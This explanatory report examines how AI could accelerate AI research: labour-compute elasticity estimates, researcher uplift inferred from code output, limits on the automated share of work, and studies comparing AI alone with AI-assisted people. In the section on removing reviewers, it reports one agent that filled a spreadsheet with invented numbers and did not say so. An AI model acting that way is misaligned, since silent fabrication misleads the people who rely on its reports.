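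The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each describe one company in one year. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook and include staff who do no research. Wages come from company accounts where these exist, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips that each company was probably using. Whitfill and Wu set research compute at one third of each company's training compute, because a press report gave that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

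The regression gives an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. They did this because researchers often need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best existing ones, and those models keep growing, so a fixed amount of compute allows fewer useful tests each year. This second version gives an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

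An invented example shows how the same history can support both results. Suppose wages double while the price of compute falls to a tenth, so that labour becomes 20 times as expensive relative to compute. A company responds by giving each researcher 400 times as much compute, which implies an elasticity of 2. Over the same period, its largest training run grows a thousandfold. A full-scale experiment now costs 100 times as much, or 50 times as much relative to wages. Each researcher can run only 0.4 times as many of these experiments, which implies an elasticity of about 0.23.

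Both versions have serious weaknesses. If the first were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate, but it does. The second uses data in which research compute is always one third of training compute, so by construction every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments in every year. Whitfill and Wu admit that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed over time.

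In one of their robustness checks, which calculates the price of compute differently, the first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89. This makes labour and compute mild complements instead of substitutes, although they describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. With data only from 2020 onwards, the estimate is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1.

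The prices may also result from the behaviour they are supposed to explain, a problem economists call endogeneity. If better research methods make each researcher more productive and better able to use compute, then wages and compute per researcher will rise together even if the two inputs are poor substitutes. Whitfill and Wu tried to avoid this by using only the variation in wages that follows local pay for skilled workers. The estimates became 2.77 and 0.13, close to the originals. This helps only if local pay affects a company's use of compute through wages alone, but an AI boom could also raise local pay.

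The two estimates lead to opposite forecasts about AI that replaces researchers. With an elasticity above 1, AI progress can accelerate without extra compute if research has high enough returns. With an elasticity below 1, it can do so only if proportional improvements become easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible because progress could then explode with human researchers alone.

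Both forecasts also assume that AI labour will combine with compute as human labour did. Whitfill and Wu assume that everyone's ability to predict the results of large experiments from small ones is fixed. If AI researchers were better at this, they would get more near-frontier results from the same chips, and the limit on research would rise.

Whitfill later discussed compute bottlenecks with Tom Cunningham in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026). They concluded that the evidence that anything, including experiments, is a bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Whitfill had argued that the available records are too weak to settle such questions. For example, data from a few laboratories leave out the outside research those laboratories build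 on.

### Why a trial with fixed compute can't help

METR's trials measured how much time AI saved on programming, which is a change in effective labour. The labour-compute elasticity affects how research output responds to that change, so a doubling of coding speed is consistent with any value of the elasticity.

Measuring research output as well would not be enough if compute stayed the same. The table gives the factor by which output rises when labour doubles, using the CES function from the first section with γ, the weight of compute, set to one half.

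| Labour-compute elasticity | Gain when compute is 1 | Gain when compute is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.83 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.21 |

The gains in the middle column are close together and the true weight of compute, γ, is unknown, so a single measured gain can't determine the elasticity. A gain of 1.41, for example, fits an elasticity of 0.5 if γ is 0.41, 1 if γ is 0.5, and 2 if γ is 0.54. Repeating the trial with ten times the compute would separate these cases, because the gain would rise if the inputs are complements and fall if they are substitutes.

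Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews in which researchers recalled a major project that had lasted at least a month. They estimated how much faster it would have gone with abundant AI workers, each 30 times as fast as a person, and the usual compute for experiments. The question addresses the right elasticity, since labour rises enormously while compute stays fixed, but the answers are guesses because nobody has worked under those conditions.

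### From researcher uplift to R&D speedup

In 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated from Anthropic's rise in code output that researcher uplift there was about 2.83. To turn a figure like this into an R&D speedup, he uses rough exponents that Ryan Greenblatt proposes in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

R&D speedup = (labour factor)^0.55 × (compute factor)^0.45

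The exponents add up to 1 because doubling the speed of both the staff and their experiments would double the speed of research. With compute unchanged, the second term is 1, so an uplift of 2.83 gives a speedup of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling the pace of research requires an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.52.

The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt also finds labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, which would change the speedup from 1.77 to 2.07 or 1.37. Doubling the pace would require an uplift of 2.7 with an exponent of 0.7, and 10 with an exponent of 0.3. The formula applies to people working faster, and increasing staff by the same factor would raise the pace less.

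Greenblatt also adjusts for larger training runs, which improve AI even without better algorithms. He attributes about two thirds of AI progress to research and one third to growth in training compute. A research speedup of 1.77 times then speeds up overall AI progress by a factor of only about 1.5. Doubling the pace of overall progress, which Anthropic uses as a threshold for dramatic acceleration, would take an uplift of about 5.3.

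All of this assumes a labour-compute elasticity of 1. The next table keeps compute fixed and labour's initial weight at 0.55, but varies the elasticity.

| Labour-compute elasticity | R&D speedup from an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift needed to double the pace | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.89 | 3.1 | unlimited |
| 1 | 1.77 | 3.52 | unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 1.28 | impossible | 1.3 |

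If labour and compute are strong complements, today's speedup is somewhat smaller, but the prospects for a much larger one are far worse. If the elasticity is below about 0.46, no amount of labour could double the pace. At Whitfill and Wu's first estimate, 2.58, the uplift of 2.83 would produce a speedup of 1.92. At an elasticity of zero, in line with their second estimate, there would be no speedup.

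Complementarity could also explain a disagreement between Greenblatt and Anthropic. Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from its own staff survey, and said that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times that size. Greenblatt doubts this because his formula gives a required uplift of only 5.3. But with the same weights and an elasticity of about 0.55, the required uplift would be close to 40. Anthropic has not published its calculation, and Greenblatt suggests that the survey answers may not correspond to any precise measure of uplift.

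Greenblatt thinks an elasticity near 1 is more realistic, at least for increases in labour of less than thirtyfold. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, he and Eli Lifland imagine a company with a normal AI company's compute but a fifth of the staff, who are less talented and have a fiftieth of the time to work. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that the normal company could make the same progress in at most about a tenth of the time. If the normal company's extra labour is that valuable, a similar increase beyond today's level should be valuable too, unless extra labour happens to stop helping at today's mix of labour and compute.

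That would not have to be a coincidence, however, because companies choose how many people to hire and how many chips to buy. If the two were strong complements, a sensible company would stop hiring at about the point where additional staff would have too little compute to use. From that point, cutting staff would greatly reduce its output, while adding staff would increase it only a little.

The elasticity matters less if compute grows with labour. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year. If it triples while researcher uplift reaches 2.83, the speedup is about 2.9 for every elasticity in the table, because both inputs grow by nearly the same factor. But if near-frontier experiments are the scarce input, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version, the extra compute helps only when training runs grow more slowly than the compute for experiments.

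## Does a measured speedup set a limit on what AI could do alone?

A measured speedup gives some information about the automated share, α, although a trial with fixed compute can't be used to estimate the labour-compute elasticity. For example, if a researcher has become twice as fast, they can't have handed nine tenths of the work to AI unless the remaining tenth now takes five times as long as before.

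### The largest automated share that fits a speedup

Suppose a researcher's work before AI consisted of a fixed set of tasks. Task i took a share wᵢ of the time, and the researcher is now sᵢ times as fast at it. If U is the speedup over the whole set, then

1/U = w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + w₃/s₃ + …

When AI does a task without a person, s is infinite and the task drops out of the sum. The remaining tasks used to take a share 1 − α of the time. If AI slows none of them, they now take at most that share, so 1/U is at most 1 − α. Rearranging gives

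α ≤ 1 − 1/U

The limit equals the share of time that AI saves, which is 50% for a U of 2, 75% for 4 and 90% for 10. There is no matching lower limit, because a person could still be working on every task at any U. A coding speedup, g, gives the same kind of limit for coding only.

Self-reports suggest that a U of 2 is realistic. In METR's early 2026 survey of AI usage (METR, 2026), the median estimates were that AI multiplied the value of respondents' work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3. If accurate, these answers would put the upper limit on the automated share between 29% and 67%.

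The proof needs a speedup measured on the tasks people did before AI, but people change what they do once AI makes some tasks faster. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift in value, and uplift on new tasks. In one example, an engineer divides the day equally between documents, which take an hour each, and pull requests, which take five hours without AI and one hour with it. The uplift is 1.67 on the old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on the new tasks, and the corresponding limits on α are 40%, 55% and 67%. The actual α is zero, because the engineer still works on every task.

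If people divide their time well, the old-task figure is the smallest of the three, so the other two give valid but looser limits. METR warns that the order can reverse when people misjudge where AI helps, and a value figure could then give a limit that is too low.

Speedups on tasks that people choose to do with AI are the least useful for setting a limit. METR analysed 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, who used the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026, and estimated that AI had made them between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on those tasks. A factor of 13 would allow an automated share of up to 92%, which is too high to be a useful limit. Some of this work also had little value. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick.

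Trials can err in the other direction if they leave out the tasks where AI helps most. The returning developers in METR's follow-up trial saved an estimated 18% of their time. If AI didn't slow down any of the work they submitted, at most about 18% of that work was automated. But an agent may have been able to finish some of the tasks they withheld from the trial alone.

### When AI slows some tasks

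METR's first trial, in which AI made developers 19% slower, would give a limit of −19%. A share can't be negative, so AI must have slowed some of the tasks. If the tasks that people still do take k times as long as before, the formula becomes

α = 1 − 1/(k·U)

For example, suppose AI takes over 60% of the work, but the other 40% takes a quarter longer because people waste time on AI drafts they can't use. The researcher then needs half the original time, so U is 2, but α is 60%, above the supposed limit of 50%. Even the 19% slowdown would fit an automated share of 21% if the remaining work took one and a half times as long.

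*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) found signs of such slowdowns. The study recorded 48 professionals, each doing one of 16 tasks in areas such as data analysis, writing and design, with whatever tools they liked. People who used AI for single steps were 24.3% faster than those who used none, while people who handed whole tasks to AI were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug the results. About a quarter of the sessions involved AI, and in a quarter of those the participant handed over the whole task, so the slowdown figure is based on about three sessions. The participants also chose how to use AI, and Wang and colleagues suggest that those who delegated everything had less expertise.

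The limit also holds only if people delegate every task AI can do alone. Developers in METR's first trial sometimes chose not to use AI. The measured speedup therefore sets a limit on the share of work AI took over during the trial, but the share it could have taken over may be larger.

### Two ways to double a researcher's speed

As in the earlier example of two tools, a U of 2 could mean that AI does half the tasks alone and is useless for the rest, or that it helps people do every task twice as fast. Suppose that in the second case AI drafts the work for each task almost instantly, and a person spends half the original time checking the draft. The table shows how different improvements in AI would change U and α if the mix of tasks stays fixed.

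| Improvement in AI | Half the tasks automated | Every task twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | U = 2, α = 50% | U = 2, α = 0% |
| AI works ten times as fast | U = 2, α = 50% | U = 2, α = 0% |
| Checking takes half as long | U = 2, α = 50% | U = 4, α = 0% |
| AI can do another quarter of the tasks alone | U = 4, α = 75% | U = 2.67, α = 25% |
| AI's drafts need no checking | U = 2, α = 50% | U unlimited, α = 100% |

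Making the AI faster would not change the measured speedup, U, in either case, because people were not waiting for it. Repeating the trial after the AI improves may also fail to tell the cases apart. If U rises from 2 to 4, the share of work that is automated could have grown from 50% to 75%, or people could be checking drafts more quickly.

A forecast based on the speedup could go most wrong in the last row. More reliable drafts make no difference if half the tasks are automated, because AI can't attempt the other half. But if every task is done at twice the speed, AI already does the work and people check it, so α goes from zero to 100% once the checks become unnecessary. In practice α would rise more gradually, since some tasks tolerate errors better than others. Still, trials could show the same U for years while AI's error rate fell towards the level at which people stop checking.

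### AI alone compared with AI and a person

Some of the best evidence that people can hold AI back comes from medicine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases, with half randomly assigned access to GPT-4. Graders scored their diagnoses, the evidence they cited and the next steps they proposed. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A trial with only the two groups of physicians would have suggested that the model added almost nothing.

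If this were typical, assisted results would set a lower limit on what AI could do alone. But Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without a physician. Clinicians had selected and summarised the information in each case, and researchers had refined the prompt. In a hospital, someone or something would have to do that work too.

An experiment on research work had the opposite result. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that tried to reproduce published findings in social science. Teams without AI succeeded 94% of the time, and teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant succeeded 91% of the time. When ChatGPT led the work with minimal human oversight, teams succeeded 37% of the time and took longer.

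Brodeur and colleagues regard the 37% as a likely lower bound on what AI could do, and newer systems can probably do better. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes an AI system that replicated a 1996 study about as well as a human team that spent roughly 45 hours on it. The people were slightly more accurate on some demographic variables, while the AI did better on the study's main finding. This is a single study, so we can't estimate a new success rate from it.

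In data science, the answer depends on which people the AI is compared with. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 29 teams, free to use any AI tools, tackled 17 prediction problems from fields such as insurance and healthcare. Three agents working alone would have ranked 9th, 10th and 11th, above the median team but below the top quarter. The agents had ten minutes per problem, while the teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions per problem. However, teams scored zero on any problem they skipped, which made the median easier to beat. Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI together outperform either alone, but the competition had no group that worked without AI.

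An AI can do better alone than a person does with its help, so an assisted result doesn't always set an upper limit on what the AI could do alone. The person can always accept the AI's work unchanged, but may not be able to tell when it is right. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses a study in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. With the same set-up and an equally accurate AI, people identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

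The pattern held across the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis, published between 2020 and mid-2023. When people were better than AI alone, people and AI together beat both, by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When AI was better alone, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. Over all the experiments, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

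Most of those experiments predate generative AI, but an update found the same overall result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Without outliers, that shortfall was 0.20. In health care, *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies, which found that clinicians working with AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

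Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in Vaccaro and colleagues' update include AI alone, so researchers still rarely collect the data needed to model replacement. A modeller cannot fill the gap by applying a fixed correction to assisted scores, because the ratio of the AI-alone score to the assisted score varies widely, from 1.21 for the physicians to 0.41 for the reproduction teams. Within one field, the ratio would probably start below 1 and rise above it as AI overtook the people using it.

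The update also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. In a small demonstration by Wang and colleagues, an agent failed a data analysis task because it couldn't find the right files. After a person gathered the files, the agent finished correctly, 68.7% faster than a person working alone. If only whole tasks count as automated, the automated share here was zero, even though AI could do most of the work. An agent that could also find the files wouldn't need the person, but the 68.7% figure doesn't show how far away such an agent is.

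### What a per-person figure leaves out

An AI that is worse than a researcher at every task could still produce more research, because a laboratory can run many copies of it around the clock. A per-person speedup mostly doesn't measure this. Suppose a researcher produces one unit of work an hour by hand, or eight in a working day. An AI system also takes an hour per unit, and the researcher needs ten minutes to review each one. The researcher can approve 48 units a day, a speedup of 6, and two copies running around the clock can produce that many. A hundred copies would produce 2,400 units a day. If each unit must be reviewed, 2,352 of those are wasted and the speedup is still 6. Without review, output would be 300 times what the researcher produces by hand, and a thousand copies would raise that to 3,000 times.

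Developers in METR's trials worked on one issue at a time, so the trials may have missed even the gains that one person can get from running several agents. Among the seven staff whose transcripts METR analysed, the person with the largest time savings ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. The sample is too small to show that running more agents caused the savings, and the extra work may have been less valuable.

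Researchers' attention can run out quickly. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach, 2026) describes teams that tried to produce an empirical paper using several AI tools. The tools generated material faster than the teams could evaluate it together, which Farach calls a "consumption bottleneck". The study was only a pilot, based on participants' reflections, logs and drafts.

Removing the reviewer would also let errors through, so the 300-fold figure overstates the gain. When an agent studied by Wang and colleagues could not read images of bills, it filled a spreadsheet with invented numbers and did not mention it. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study of reproduction teams, reported that AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more major errors per team than AI-led teams,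 and that teams without AI found the most. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) also concludes that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable, although it compared four conditions with only 20 runs each.

How much this matters depends on how much damage an undetected error does. Suppose a fifth of the AI's units are flawed, each good unit is worth 1, and each undetected flawed unit does 3 units' worth of damage. The 2,400 unreviewed units then have a net value of 480, far more than the 38 or so good units that the reviewer would have approved. If each error does 5 units' worth of damage, the net value is −480. The unreviewed work breaks even when each error does 4 units' worth of damage. If only 2% of units were flawed, it would break even at 49, so a modest gain in reliability could make unreviewed work worthwhile in many more settings.

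Research errors vary in how much they waste. A failed training run wastes some compute, while a false result that other researchers build on can waste months. An AI system might therefore work without review on experiments that are easy to repeat, long before anyone trusted it to decide what a laboratory should work on.

### Why firms keep people in tasks that AI could do

Even when AI could do a task without a person, paying for the necessary accuracy may cost more than keeping someone to handle the remaining cases. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, model this choice. In simplified notation, the cost of a task is

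cost = W·(1 − δ·q) + κ

W is what the task costs when people do all of it, and δ is the share of their time that AI could in principle replace. The firm chooses q, the fraction of that share that AI actually replaces. A higher q requires a more accurate system, which raises κ, the cost of building and running it. Each further gain in accuracy takes more data and computing power than the last, so κ rises steeply as q approaches 1. Li and colleagues call any q between 0 and 1 partial automation, whether people review the AI's work or do the parts it doesn't.

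The next table uses invented costs for a task that AI could take over completely (δ = 1). In this example, κ consists only of development costs, which stay the same however much work the system does.

| AI system | Development cost | Total if W = $100,000 | Total if W = $1 million | Total if W = $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Replaces 80% of labour | $10,000 | $30,000 | $210,000 | $2,010,000 |
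| Replaces 95% of labour | $40,000 | $45,000 | $90,000 | $540,000 |
| Replaces all labour | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |

The smallest firm does best with the system that replaces 80% of labour. A trial there would find its staff working five times as fast, which implies that at most 80% of their work is automated, even though the firm could buy full automation for $150,000. A firm with a hundred times as much work would buy full automation. Both firms have access to the same technology, and their speedups differ only because one has more work.

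Li and colleagues calibrated the model to computer vision, using surveys of 3,778 experts and experiments on how accuracy improves with data and model size. They found that it would be worthwhile for a typical firm to automate about 11% of the labour costs in tasks exposed to computer vision, mostly through partial automation. When a provider can spread development costs over the whole economy, the share worth automating rises sharply, and most systems that firms adopt replace the large majority of the work.

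They argue that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, rather than just a stage on the way to full automation. Their case is weaker for AI research. The model leaves out any benefit from AI outperforming people, and it holds wages and the set of tasks fixed. It also assumes the firm pays to improve a system's accuracy on one particular task. An AI company develops general models to sell to millions of customers, so using them in its own research adds little to the development cost. That puts it closer to the right-hand column of the table.

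Running costs, by contrast, grow with the amount of work. A laboratory might make an agent more reliable by having it attempt each task 20 times and compare the results, but it would have to pay for 20 attempts on every task. If a ten-minute check by a researcher costs less, even a very large laboratory will keep the researcher. A fall in the price of compute could then lead the laboratory to remove people from the task without any improvement in the AI's abilities, and no one could have predicted this from the speedups measured beforehand.

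## What does a jump in code output imply about researcher uplift?

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. By May, Anthropic's AI, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the merged code, while engineers directed and reviewed the work. But models of AI research need researcher uplift (U), the factor by which AI raises the value of all of a researcher's work, and coding is only part of that work.

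### Three measures of uplift

People change what they work on once AI speeds up some tasks, which is why METR's note on task substitution, from May 2026, separates three measures:

- Uplift on old tasks is the time that a typical day's tasks from before AI would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Uplift in value is the value of a day's work with AI, divided by its value without AI, when people can choose different tasks in each case.
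- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio of times as for old tasks, but for the tasks that people choose once they have AI.

If people divide their time well, then

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The first inequality holds because a person who gets AI can keep the old mix of tasks, so any change they make must add value beyond the time saved. The second holds because a person without AI would not have chosen the new mix, so the time they would need to reproduce it overstates what they lose by not having AI. Economists use the same reasoning to work out how price changes affect the cost of living.

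In METR's example, an engineer writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests. The old tasks would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new tasks would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 50%. The uplift in value is somewhere between the two. If AI makes pull requests five times as fast, as in the previous section's example, the uplift is 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks.

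The spread also depends on the task elasticity. METR's figure of 124% assumes an elasticity of 1 between documents and pull requests. The next table shows the uplifts, as factors, for other elasticities with the same fivefold speedup.

| Task elasticity | Old tasks | Value | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.91 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 3 | 4.33 |

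At an elasticity of zero, the engineer needs documents and pull requests in fixed proportions, so the mix doesn't change and the three measures agree. At an elasticity of 2, the engineer spends five sixths of the day on pull requests. The old-task figure then understates the value by almost half, and the new-task figure overstates it by 44%.

Estimates of uplift can also be wrong when they apply a speedup measured on some tasks to a broad category of work. METR discusses a 2025 estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by roughly 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it made those tasks about five times as fast. Because the weights describe work from before AI, the estimate should be too low, if anything. But METR suspects it is too high, because the fivefold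 speedup comes from particular requests that people chose to make, such as translating a paragraph, and may not apply to the rest of a translator's job. Code is a similarly broad category, and AI may help with some kinds of code far more than others.

Epoch AI applied a new-task measure to the engineers who build Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the 41 core contributors produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI on 8% of the days they worked, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else. The estimates are also rough, since the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest for the median pull request.

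### What technical workers report

As METR had expected, respondents to its early 2026 survey reported a larger gain in speed (a median of 3x) than in value (1.4x to 2x). Suppose someone spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI doesn't help with anything else. Their speed has risen by a factor of 3.9 (0.9 + 0.1 × 30), even if the website has little value.

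METR asked respondents about value in three ways: how long it would have taken them to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves, working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value AI accounted for. METR designed the third question to match the first, but the answers to the two differed noticeably, so some of the range from 1.4 to 2 comes from the wording.

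The 349 respondents included 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. METR found them mainly through GitHub, university directories, its own staff and their contacts, and the social network X. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may have unusual views on AI. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. They knew that developers in METR's first trial had overestimated AI's help, and this may have made them more careful or led them to overcorrect.

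METR also looked closely at seven people who had given at least two value estimates of 10 or more. It could inspect the published work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The survey is stronger evidence that speed gains exceed value gains than it is of how large either gain is.

### Kwa's model

Records of code output avoid some of these problems because nobody has to imagine a month without AI. In a July 2026 note, Kwa uses Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output to estimate U, the uplift in value. A U of 2 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher work twice as fast at everything.

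The model combines code and all other work, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues, in a CES function. The elasticity σ in it is a task elasticity between coding and the rest. Researchers divide a fixed amount of time between the two so as to produce the most value. AI multiplies the code they write per hour by the coding speedup, g, and doesn't affect their other work. The result is

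U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and M is the factor by which their code output rises. At σ = 1, these become U = g^β and M = g.

The first formula averages a speedup of g on coding with a speedup of 1 on everything else, weighted by the time each used to take. The elasticity σ determines the kind of average. At σ = 2 it is the arithmetic mean, and at σ = 0 it is the harmonic mean, which equals the uplift on old tasks.

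The second formula allows for changes in how long people spend coding. If σ is above 1, people spend more of the day coding when coding gets faster, so their code output rises by more than g. If σ is below 1, they shift time to the other work that now limits their progress, and code output rises by less than g. A company's records show M, whereas a trial such as METR's estimates g.

Kwa sets M at 8 and β at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. For comparison, the last column of the table shows U if the known figure were a coding speedup of 8 instead of an eightfold rise in output.

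| σ | Coding speedup (g) implied by M = 8 | Share of time spent coding with AI | U from M = 8 | U from g = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 4.5 |

If output rises eightfold, U stays within 3% of 2.83 across this range, even though the coding speedup varies almost fivefold. If instead the coding speedup is fixed at 8, U ranges from about 2.2 to 4.5. Kwa therefore prefers to estimate uplift from output records rather than measured speedups.

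### Why the elasticity hardly matters at eight times the code

METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* explains that a change in σ has two opposite effects on U. Suppose σ rises slightly above 1. Researchers now spend more hours coding, so the same eightfold output implies a smaller speedup per hour, which lowers U. But each unit of speedup is also worth more, because code can better replace other work, which raises U.

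Kwa's approximation near σ = 1 shows the size of each effect:

change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β)·[−ln M + (ln M)²/2]·(σ − 1)

The first term in the square brackets comes from the change in hours and the second from the greater value of the speedup. They cancel when ln M = 2, or M = e², which is about 7.39. At M = 8 the bracket is 0.08, so raising σ by 1 changes U by only about 2%.

The cancellation is a coincidence that depends on the size of Anthropic's increase. With β still at one half, the same formulas give these values of U for other increases:

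| Rise in code output (M) | U if σ = 0.5 | U if σ = 1 | U if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.53 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| 8 | 2.75 | 2.83 | 2.91 |
| 20 | 3.36 | 4.47 | 5.96 |
| 100 | 3.85 | 10 | 26 |

If code output reached 100 times its old level, the estimates would differ by a factor of almost seven. With an elasticity of 0.5, U could never exceed 4, the same limit as in Tadepalli's model when AI can do half the tasks. The agreement at M = 8 therefore doesn't justify ignoring σ when modelling what happens when AI writes practically unlimited code.

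The estimate is also far more sensitive to β than to σ. At σ = 1, U would be 1.87 if researchers had spent 30% of their time coding before AI, exactly 2 if they had spent a third, and 4.29 if they had spent 70%. Kwa acknowledges considerable uncertainty about β but doesn't vary it, and Anthropic has not published how its researchers divide their time.

The model's estimate of the value of code is based on how much time people choose to spend on it, so it also depends on their choosing well. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that AI makes coding eight times as fast. Researchers do best if they cut coding from half the day to about 26%, which raises code output 4.2-fold and gives a U of 2.18. If they keep coding for half the day because they enjoy it, code output rises eightfold, but U is only 1.78. An observer who saw the eightfold rise and assumed that researchers had divided their time well would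 estimate a U of 2.75. Kwa acknowledges that writing code may be more fun than it used to be, and that company policy and habit also affect how people spend their time.

### How much of the new code counts?

The formulas treat every line of code as equally valuable. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality, though the company doesn't reward staff for writing more lines. At σ = 1 and β = 0.5, a fourfold rise in useful code would give a U of 2, so Kwa's conclusion that uplift exceeds 2 holds only if useful code rose by more than half the reported factor of eight.

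AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a quick plotting script, more than code whose errors would be costly. Kwa models these two types of code as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. He assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of that on low-stakes code. If the two types took equal time before AI, an eightfold rise in total lines implies speedups of 2.8 on high-stakes code and 22.6 on low-stakes code. Researchers then spend about a quarter of their coding time on low-stakes code, which makes up about three quarters of the lines. The value of all code rises about sixfold, and U is 2.49. Over the mixes of code that Kwa considers plausible, U ranges from 2.33 to 2.66.

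AI may also write more lines than a person would to do the same job. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed issues both with and without AI, and they added 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Kwa calls the 1.83 estimate sketchy. If it applied at Anthropic, the rise in code after correcting for the extra lines would be 4.4-fold, and with the two types of code, U would be between 1.84 and 2.08.

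Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than that. Output per person rose from 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. But AI was already writing most of the code at the start of this period, and newer models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones. He concedes, though, that researchers may also let code bloat when they produce it too fast to read.

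Researchers also write code that they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for viewing long agent runs and a complete reworking of a project's statistics to check one result. If someone who chooses well spends an hour with AI on code that would have taken 25 hours by hand, instead of an hour on ordinary coding, each of those 25 hours' worth of code must be at least 4% as valuable as an hour's worth of ordinary code. That minimum is very low, however. If half of Anthropic's new code were worth a tenth as much as the old, the useful increase would again be 4.4-fold and U about 2.1.

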